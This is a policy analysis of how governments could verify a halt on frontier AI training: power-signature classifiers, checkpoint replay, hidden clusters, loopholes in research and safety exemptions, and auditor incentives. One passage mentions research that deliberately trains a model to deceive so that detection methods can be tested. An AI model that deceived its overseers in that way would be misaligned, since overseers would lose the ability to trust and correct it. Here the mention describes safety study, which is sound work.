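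A halt would probably need a similar exemption for recommender systems, since few governments would want to shut down online shopping and video apps. The halt could require companies to keep exempt work on separate chips and declare the code they run there. Inspectors could then compare what runs on those chips with what a recommender system needs, which is easier than searching a mixed cluster for one forbidden job.

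### What an observer can learn from outside

Cloud bills can rule out small customers without anyone reading their code or data. A customer that used 50,000 H100-hours almost certainly didn't do a training run that needs about 700,000. But bills can't show what a large customer did with its hours.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists the number of chips and the way they are connected among the clues for classifying a workload, and suggests taking measurements from network switches as well as from the chips. Chips that train one model together have to combine their results at every step, which usually produces large, regular exchanges of data across the whole cluster. Chips that serve customers can work in smaller groups, and their traffic rises and falls with demand.

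Power use can reveal even more, because the hardware draws current differently during each part of a training step. Two experiments in 2026 measured how well a computer can recognise training from such physical signs.

Rahman and Tajdari used once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell-generation data-centre chip. The jobs included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a chip was training, and more than 99% accurate on undisguised jobs run on a chip model it had not been trained on. But the largest machines in the test had only eight chips, and the whole data set covers about 117 chip-hours.

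In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electricity from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The models it was tested on were absent from its training data. The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training, because the chip mostly moves data during that phase and draws less power. Every training recording in the test included at least one complete update, so inspectors of a real run would have to record for long enough to capture one.

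A determined operator may be able to disguise these signals. Rahman and Tajdari's method also depends on readings that the operator can't falsify, which would require protected hardware and software. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would belong to the inspector, but someone would have to install it and probably stay on site to guard it.

Honest operators would also set off many false alarms at large sites. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the stretches of permitted work it examined. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only inference would have about 300 wrongly flagged at any moment. Repeated readings would clear many of them if the errors were random, but a classifier is likely to keep making the same mistake about the same job. An authority could use the alarms to decide where to look, as long as it didn't treat them as proof.

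Even a perfect classifier could show only that a chip was training, not whether it was training an approved model, a recommender or a forbidden model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that workload classification is useful but too coarse to complete any part of the verification they describe.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

A company that knows when and how it will be tested can prepare for the test. American regulators used to check diesel cars mainly in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a set driving pattern. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The same cars polluted far more on the road.

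Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Their May 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. For more than a year, the company blamed technical problems. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

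The engineers used their own instruments and didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get hold of a car and drive it. Data centres are closed to outsiders, so an authority would need a legal right to install its own equipment and to choose what to check without warning. It would also have to act faster than the car regulators did, since a banned run may take only weeks.

### Making the operator commit to a record

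A stronger method is to make the operator keep a detailed record of its work, then repeat parts of it. For a training run, it would go like this:

1. The operator declares the job, including the program, the data and the model it starts from.
2. During the run, the operator saves the state of the model at regular intervals. The work between one saved state and the next is a segment.
3. The operator calculates a short digital fingerprint of each saved state and gives the fingerprints to the inspector. They don't reveal the model, but changing even one number in a saved file would change its fingerprint. The operator can't rewrite the record later without the inspector noticing.
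4. The inspector then chooses some segments at random.
5. The operator hands over the files for those segments. The inspector checks them against the fingerprints, starts from the first saved state, repeats the computation and compares the result with the second.

The order of the third and fourth steps is essential because an operator that knew in advance which segments would be checked could run those honestly and invent the others. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking researchers' training runs, therefore picks the segments with a random number that doesn't exist until the researcher has committed to the record. It also lets the researcher save storage by deleting the segments that weren't picked.

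The comparison has to allow for small differences, because two chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. These differences can grow over many steps. *SciCheck* therefore measures the gap between the two results relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment. Researchers are also working on ways to reproduce results exactly, which would leave less room for dispute over a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is an example of this work for inference.

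Saving states more often reduces the computation needed to repeat each segment but takes more storage. *OVIG* (2026), a similar design, lets users adjust the interval. In one test in *ReplayAudit* (2026), fine-tuning part of a model with 7 billion parameters took about 363 seconds, and the check took about 145 seconds, or 40% as long. That share should be much smaller for a long run, because the number of segments an inspector needs to check depends mainly on how much of the record is false and hardly at all on its length.

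Suppose that a tenth of the segments are false and that repeating a false one always exposes it. Each random check then has a 90% chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that 22 checks all miss the fraud is 0.9^22, or just under 10%. An inspector who makes 22 checks would therefore catch the fraud about nine times in ten. If repeating a false segment exposed it only half the time, the inspector would need 45 checks for the same odds.

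A company that lied about less of its work would be harder to catch. The table applies the same calculation to a cluster of 10,000 H100s running for a year at 40% of top speed. The last column shows how many operations the company could do in the time covered by the false part of the record.

| Share of the record that is false | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Operations hidden in a year |
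|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 230 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

A false record covering 1% of the year would hide enough computation for a training run above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. One covering 0.1% would hide enough to break the limit on post-training. A few thousand checks a year may still be feasible, since each could be short and mostly automated. A government might find it harder to get companies to keep records this detailed for every job.

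Checking permitted work other than training by rerunning it requires different methods. For inference, Baker and colleagues suggest repeating a random sample of customers' requests. An inspector can rerun a simulation from a saved state, as with training. Baker and colleagues also point out that some scientific work could move to ordinary processors, so it would no longer use AI chips. Repeating inference reduces privacy because the operator must store customers' requests, including ones they would not want an inspector to read.

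The inspector also needs a place to repeat the work without being able to steal the company's model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build and guard together. Inspectors would check the company's files there and release little more than a verdict. A government that only wanted to check its own companies could use its own secure cluster, but other governments would then have to trust the verdict.

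The table assumes that an operator can't produce a convincing record of work it never did. Baker and colleagues say this isn't yet certain. Researchers have proposed extra tests to detect invented records, but have tried them only in limited experiments and can't rule out new kinds of forgery.

### Work and chips that nobody declared

An entirely truthful record may still be incomplete. *SciCheck* and *ReplayAudit* check whether someone did the work they claimed to have done. An operator breaking a halt might do all its declared work and a forbidden run as well. Baker and colleagues therefore separate declared uses of chips from undeclared ones, and they divide each into two tasks:

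- For declared uses, inspectors have to check that the description is true and that the work it describes is allowed.
- For undeclared uses, they have to look for extra work on known chips and for chips that nobody has told them about.

Inspectors can look for undeclared work on known chips by comparing the declared jobs with the chips' total computing time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and declares inference jobs that total 6 × 10^23 operations. At 40% of top speed, those jobs would take about 420,000 chip-hours. The remaining 300,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 4 × 10^23 operations, four times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

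But the company may have run its inference inefficiently. At 23% of top speed, the same jobs would fill the whole month. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Inspectors could estimate what a competent operator would achieve and ask for an explanation if the company fell far short. They could also look at power use during the unexplained hours, where a classifier would be more useful than on its own.

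None of these checks would find a warehouse with 1,000 H100s that the company never declared, because there would be no bill, no record to sample and no probe on the cables. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier work on verification also treats finding chips and checking their use as separate goals. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden chips by tracking a random sample of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with help from inspections and intelligence agencies. Chips that companies bought before the halt would be a particular problem, because nobody would have tracked them from the start.

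A company would choose whichever method was least likely to fail. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, better checks on declarations would do little to stop a company that could get enough chips for a hidden cluster. Those checks would still raise its costs, since it would have to buy and run separate hardware even though it already had enough.

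### What is ready, and what someone still has to build

Baker and colleagues reviewed the technical literature and interviewed 18 experts to find out how states could do all four tasks. They describe six layers of verification that could in principle work largely independently of one another.

| Layer | What it does | State in July 2025 | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of their own work | Leading chips have some, but skilled attackers can probably break them | Design features that resist the chips' owner, and put them into new chips |
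| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | Mostly proposals | Build fast enough taps, and software to match the traffic with declared jobs |
| Sensors and reruns | Meters measure power use, and inspectors repeat declared work | Early methods, with unsolved problems | Predict how much time and power each job needs, detect invented records, build secure clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Usable soon | Little technology, but the effect is uncertain |
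| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Usable soon | Little technology, but the effect is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations by their own means | In use for other treaties | Little technology, but the effect is uncertain |

The three layers that depend on people could start quickly, but Baker and colleagues expect that a violator could get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. Scale is part of the difficulty. A tap on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a sample or analyse the data as it passed. Precise power measurements might need millions of sensors, one for every chip. If the security features in existing chips proved inadequate, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

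Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford, writing in the same month, similarly judged that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but they estimated that states could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new security features inside the chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's hardware. The estimate of several months looks optimistic for a whole system, because the neutral data centre doesn't exist and Harack and colleagues themselves say that the cost and difficulty of installing network devices at scale are open questions.

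In 2026, the two classification experiments showed that power readings carry useful information, and *SciCheck* and *ReplayAudit* provided working procedures for repeating segments. Network taps are at an earlier stage: *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. Nobody appears to have tested a complete system on a commercial data centre with thousands of chips and an operator that wanted to cheat.

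Under a halt, these methods would also have to catch smaller projects than Baker and colleagues designed them for. They want to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they accept that smaller ones may be lost in the margin of error. Even 2,000 H100s working for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations at 40% of top speed, four times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training and forty times its limit on post-training. Harack and colleagues assume that inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. But they consider it nearly impossible to fully control fine-tuning once copies of a model have spread widely, because small changes to a model need little computing power.

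## What could a company do under research and safety exemptions?

A company that disguises a training run has to keep lying to inspectors. It would be safer to find an exemption that covers, or nearly covers, what it wants to do and argue the case openly. Any halt that governments could agree on would probably contain such exemptions, because hospitals, drug companies and carmakers all use AI models, and few politicians would want to stop them from training new ones. When Casar presented his bill with Sanders, he told reporters that it wouldn't pause all AI and that he hoped for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call.

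Safety research has an even better claim to an exemption because it is a large part of a halt's purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers have spent years solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers can't make that progress if their experiments are illegal.

### Exempt work that improves general models

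A company could truthfully have called the whole InstructGPT project alignment research, even though it also made a much better product. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, was a version of its model GPT-3 trained further on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers had helped to develop the technique as a way of getting AI to follow human intentions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By OpenAI's figures, the extra training for the largest version took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed and half the amount at which the MIRI draft would require a report.

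Some safety tests require training a more dangerous model. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what a malicious user could do with it. This was a sensible precaution, but it produced a model with abilities that a halt is supposed to prevent.

Applications cause a similar problem. In 2024 the self-driving company Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose Gemini. The developer of such a system could argue that a car must understand unusual signs and police gestures, and that improving the general model is the best way to achieve this. The developer may well be right, but it would still end up with a better general model.

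### Permission to train above the ban

Article IV of the MIRI draft lets the coalition's technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. A carve-out may allow training runs above the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, under the body's oversight. It may also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so officials would need a reason to refuse. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out.

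The draft is unclear about post-training. It bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, but the carve-out clause mentions only the higher limit. Suppose a company wants to post-train an existing model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP to make a medical assistant. It could argue that the run qualifies for the presumption because it lies between 10^22 and 10^24. The technical body could reply that the draft bans the run outright. One sentence could settle the point, and negotiators would need to add it because medical products and safety tests often start from an existing model.

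*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead requires two-thirds of the votes on a 15-member council for a carve-out. Ordinary runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can extend the deadline as often as it likes. A company could exploit this by submitting many long applications to an understaffed office. The MIRI draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so delay hurts the company. But if each government has a favourite developer, the two might trade approvals.

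A carve-out under the MIRI draft would let a company train a larger model, but not with a new method. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors check that the code complies. Inspectors can also ask for copies of the model during training, and the technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

Article IV requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, and the list doesn't apply to them. A registered cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed could complete a run of that size in about seven hours, or about 1,250 in a year. Developers normally try out new methods on small models first, so this would be enough for a serious research programme. The draft counts a "large-scale" search for the best training settings as a single training run, but the company would say it was running 1,250 separate studies, and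 officials would have to decide how similar two experiments must be to count as one.

### Which research the draft would stop

The research restrictions in Article VIII cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in designing or making AI chips. A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled (monitored by governments) or banned. The draft allows and even encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

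The draft restricts a training improvement if it would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. A company with twenty small improvements could maintain that none of them was significant. A company could also make a restricted discovery by accident while doing permitted research. For example, a drug company might find a way to train a model of molecules with a third of the usual computation, and the method might work equally well on text. The draft has a procedure for reporting such accidents, but the company would have to recognise the accident and be willing to report it.

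The draft treaty's coverage of inference research also has gaps. The article's list mentions training methods, while the commentary by Scher and colleagues says the ban would need to cover better inference algorithms too. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompting. A company could assign its best researchers to get more out of existing models and cite the treaty's text if anyone objected.

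The research division can change the boundaries in response to new information or requests from researchers and organisations. It needs this power because no treaty could anticipate every experiment, but it also means companies can lobby for changes at any time. Large developers would have more lawyers and technical experts for this than a university laboratory, and probably more than the division.

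An American company could also challenge a ban on publishing training methods in court. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person had worked it out. Nobody knows whether that rule violates the constitutional right to free speech, and a ban on publishing training methods would raise the same question. The government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

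### Why research matters when training is capped

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. That figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months. After three years of threefold falls, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 10^24 divided by 27, or about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

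The estimate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or an annual factor between 5.3 and 1.8. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) challenged the assumption that one factor applies to models of every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain between 2012 and 2023. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier estimate. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage increases with the amount of computation.

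A hundredfold gain over eleven years averages about 1.5 times a year. The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP. The last column assumes 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their top speed.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
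| 1.5 times (small models, Gundlach and colleagues) | 3 × 10^23 | 18 months |
| 1.8 times (slow end of the 2024 range) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 3 times (the draft's assumption) | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 5.3 times (fast end of the 2024 range) | 7 × 10^21 | 12 days |

In the last row, the run would fall below the limit for reporting, so a company could do it lawfully without telling anyone.

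In December 2025 Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, posted a still higher estimate in a quick analysis called *Catch-up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which he warned might contain major mistakes. It estimated how fast the compute needed to match an existing AI ability falls. The decline probably includes gains from training small models on the answers of larger ones, which a halt could restrict separately. A factor of 60 is hard to believe as a lasting trend, but even one year of it would cut the compute needed for an ability from 10^24 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^22.

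Gundlach and colleagues' findings are mostly good news for a halt, because a cap on training would keep models at the sizes where progress has been slower. But the findings also suggest that progress comes in jumps, which makes it harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues note that, by the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. If a company made a discovery like that during a halt, regulators might have no warning.

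These figures cover a period when people did nearly all the research. Reason reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in a period ending in October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A company under a halt could still use its existing models as research assistants unless the rules on research prohibited it.

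All these trends also depend on continued research. If the ban on research worked, the computation needed would stop falling. If it worked on everyone except one company with a generous exemption, only that company would benefit from further reductions.

### Exemptions in American and European law

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill covers only systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. A company could train systems just below that limit without claiming any exemption. If the computation needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then after three years those systems could match ones that take almost 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train now.

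The bill's ban on "precursor" traits is a bigger problem for safety researchers. Casar's examples include a system's ability to deceive humans and its ability to modify its own functions. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive so they can test whether their methods detect it, as Anthropic did in its 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Under the bill, even possessing such a model would be illegal. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar mentions no exemption for safety research. But under their plan the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which somebody would have to study first. Congress would probably have to write an exemption, and then every developer with a safety team could apply for it.

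The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the opposite problem. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. These exclusions make sense in a product safety law, but they would undermine a halt. All initial training takes place before a model is released, so the second exclusion would exempt nearly everything the halt was meant to ban, and a company that never released its model could rely on it forever.

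### Whaling under a scientific permit

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, lets any member government give its citizens permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set the number and the conditions. In 1982 the members voted to suspend commercial whaling from the mid-1980s. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987 and killed more than 6,700 minke whales there over 18 years. A non-profit institute held the permits and sold the meat to help pay for the research. The sale was lawful because, under the convention, whales killed for science should be processed as far as practicable.

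In 2005 Japan started a second programme, with a yearly target of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The whaling commission's scientific committee could review such plans but couldn't refuse them. Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010, and in March 2014 the court ruled against the second programme by 12 votes to 4.

The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research and whether its design and implementation were reasonable given its stated objectives. It accepted that the programme could broadly count as research. But Japan had hardly considered non-lethal methods and hadn't properly explained how it set its targets. The programme was supposed to study how several whale species competed, yet Japan had killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers,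 neither related to the programme's objectives. The court concluded that the permits weren't for scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

Judges using this test don't have to find that anyone lied about their motives. A regulator could ask the same kinds of questions about an AI project, such as why a safety evaluation needs 5 × 10^23 operations and whether it could use an existing model instead.

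Japan obeyed the judgment by ending that programme and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it changed the terms on which it accepted the court's jurisdiction, to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea. It then launched a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, although an expert panel had said that the proposal didn't demonstrate a need to kill them. The new programme ran for four seasons. Japan left the convention in June 2019, gave up the Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

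The ruling reduced the killing, but it came 27 years after the first permits. Japan's government also wanted the permits to continue. An AI company whose government supported the halt would find it harder to abuse exemptions, unless the officials who granted them were also responsible for promoting the industry.

### The pause on virus research

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. The pause didn't cover tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects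 and that his agency had exempted 10 of them, so about half of the affected work resumed before the pause ended in December 2017.

A dispute over one grant shows how much depended on definitions. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, was using NIH money to study bat coronaviruses, partly through the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause applied to this work. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and NIH agreed, on condition that EcoHealth stop and notify the agency if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain.

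NIH told Congress in October 2021 that mice infected with one engineered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. NIH also said that the viruses in the project were too genetically distant from the virus that causes Covid-19 to have become it. In 2023 the health department's inspector general found that NIH hadn't monitored the grant effectively, that one progress report was almost two years late, and that EcoHealth couldn't obtain scientific records from Wuhan. When a congressional committee asked in 2024 whether NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, NIH's deputy director said that depended on the definition.

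The policy that replaced the pause kept the test of what one could reasonably anticipate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the policy still gave officials no standard for applying that test. Both policies applied through federal funding, so they didn't bind laboratories that used private or foreign money. An AI halt would need to bind everyone, because the leading developers don't depend on research grants.

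### Designing an exemption

Prior approval is probably the most useful safeguard, because a court can order a company to delete a model but the staff will remember how they made it. The approval should cover the starting model, the method and the amount of computation as well as the purpose, because a purpose such as "medical research" excludes very little. Asking the questions from the whaling judgment before a run would work better than asking them years afterwards.

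A narrow list of exemptions makes approvals easier. An exemption for a model that takes in X-ray images and returns a diagnosis leaves less to argue about than one for "medical technology". But a list needs constant updating and tends to favour methods that established companies already use. Doubtful cases could be treated as they are under the nuclear secrecy law, which restricts everything in a dangerous field until an authority releases it. Applying that rule to all of AI would stop a lot of harmless work, so it would suit only research on general training methods.

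Governments could also publish the holder, purpose and FLOP of each permit. Competitors would have a reason to read the permits, and these details would be enough for them to report suspicious ones, at no cost to the regulator. Publishing the method as well might spread the improvements that the halt is meant to prevent. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would receive information about declared runs, while under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the agency would keep that information to itself unless there was a violation.

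Reviewers need the power to refuse applications, which the whaling committee lacked, and they shouldn't depend on the applicant for money or future jobs. That independence may be hard to arrange. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and many of the people qualified to judge an application have worked with some of them.

Permits should also expire. The judges in the whaling case criticised Japan's open-ended programme and said a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. With AI, a fixed limit on computation also permits more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a permit for 10^24 FLOP would, in its second year, allow a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. Annual renewal would let officials lower the limit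 and check whether the earlier work had produced any of the promised results.

### Would strict exemptions choke safety research?

Strict rules could damage the research that a halt is meant to allow time for. Under Article VIII, a technique like the one behind InstructGPT might count as banned research because it made models much more useful. A small university group can't easily wait for American and Chinese inspectors to visit its data centre, while a large company can employ people to handle the paperwork. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepted that a temporary pause lasting years might be necessary, but opposed the plan for a permanent, unilateral ban.

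A deeper disagreement is whether researchers can learn enough from today's models. Some AI companies hope to do alignment research with more capable systems, which a cap on training would prevent them from building. Scher and colleagues consider that plan an irresponsible gamble, since the early systems might be misaligned or unable to solve the problem. If they are wrong, strict exemptions could make a halt last much longer.

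A lot of safety research doesn't need an exemption. Researchers could study how existing models work, test them for deception and try to control them, all without training anything. Developers have already trained dozens of models above the draft's limit, so there would be plenty to study. Post-training on the scale of InstructGPT would also fall below the computing limit for reporting, if the research rules allowed the method. Governments could protect this work by naming it in the text of the halt and giving small groups quick decisions on borderline cases.

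Governments could provide a shared, guarded cluster for experiments that need a forbidden model, and require the model to stay there. Companies could take the safety results with them, so only those that wanted the model itself would have little reason to apply. Someone would have to pay for the cluster and decide who could use it, and the researchers would still leave with whatever they had learned about training.

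## What could auditors and inspectors find?

Permits, customer checks and training records all depend on someone comparing what a company wrote down with what it did. An auditor checks the company's records against a standard, usually by appointment. An embedded evaluator spends weeks or months inside the company studying its models and safety practices. An inspector works for a government or a treaty body and may have the power to enter a building without warning.

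Suppose a company secretly carries out a banned 39-day run on 758 H100s, the case worked out earlier for rented chips. The table shows what each of these people could normally see of it.

| Evidence | Auditor | Embedded evaluator | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Invoices and the list of company assets | Usually nothing | The chips themselves, and the seller's records |
| Electricity bills | Monthly totals | Usually nothing | Hourly data from the supplier, and readings on site |
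| Cloud invoices | Those in the company's own name | Usage figures that the company shares | The provider's own records |
| Payments to affiliates | Large ones | Usually nothing | Bank records on both sides |
| Staff assignments | Payroll and job titles | What staff say, within agreed limits | Answers from anyone the law lets the inspector question |
| Code and model files | Rarely any | Those for the agreed projects | Copies of anything found on the premises |

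### Sums too small for a financial audit

Buying the 758 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $23 million, while renting them for the run would cost about $2.1 million. With cooling, the cluster would draw roughly a megawatt, or about 1% of the load in a 100-megawatt data centre. Electricity for the 39 days would cost about $80,000 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Financial auditors deliberately skip errors too small to mislead investors, and a common rule of thumb sets that threshold at 0.5% to 1% of revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the threshold would be at least $50 million, more than twice the price of the hidden chips. A 2024 survey of 1,921 fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that external auditors had uncovered only 3% of them. Most of the cases involved employees defrauding their employer, so the figure is a rough guide at best, but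 managers have even more control than employees over what an auditor sees.

Auditors also miss large sums when they rely on the client's papers. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. According to the Financial Times, its auditor, EY, didn't ask a Singapore bank directly for years whether it held the money. An auditor of an AI company could avoid that mistake by getting figures from chip makers, electricity suppliers and cloud providers, and comparing them with the company's own.

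A compliance audit under a halt would count chip-hours instead of dollars, but it would have a similar problem of scale. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A developer with 100,000 H100s could supply that in seven hours, or about 1% of its monthly capacity. Chips in a large cluster are usually broken or idle more than 1% of the time, so an auditor who saw only monthly totals would have no reason to be suspicious. The auditor would need records for each job and a way to verify them.

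### The trial in Gujarat

Even an auditor who finds a violation may not report it. The best evidence is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a randomised trial among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions several times a year and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

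The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. In the control group, plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, Duflo and colleagues changed three things:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, at the same spot, soon after the auditor had left.

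In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors in the control group, who worked under the old system, reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat checks found that 59% did. Many of the readings these auditors reported were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The improvement also appeared when the same auditor worked under both systems, so it came from the terms of the job, not from hiring more honest people.

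The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the largest cuts came from the plants that had been furthest above the limit. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audit scheme in 2015. The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

Governments enforcing a halt could copy this design fairly easily. Companies would pay a levy into a pool, an authority would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat some of their work. But only a handful of organisations can currently audit an AI developer, so a company could often guess which one it would get. The small number also creates a conflict of interest unrelated to fees, because an evaluator that needs an invitation to get access may worry that it won't be invited back after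 a harsh report.

The bigger difference is that an auditor in Gujarat could learn the truth by measuring honestly, because a factory chimney is easy to find. The reform worked on auditors who could have done this but reported false readings. An auditor of an AI company might report everything honestly and still miss a training run because nobody had told them about the cluster.

### Evaluators inside the companies

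Someone who works at the company every day might notice more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (promises to slow AI development). Leading developers also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

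The first team came from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Six of its employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it also decides what belongs in them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and justifies the secrecy on the grounds that some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors.

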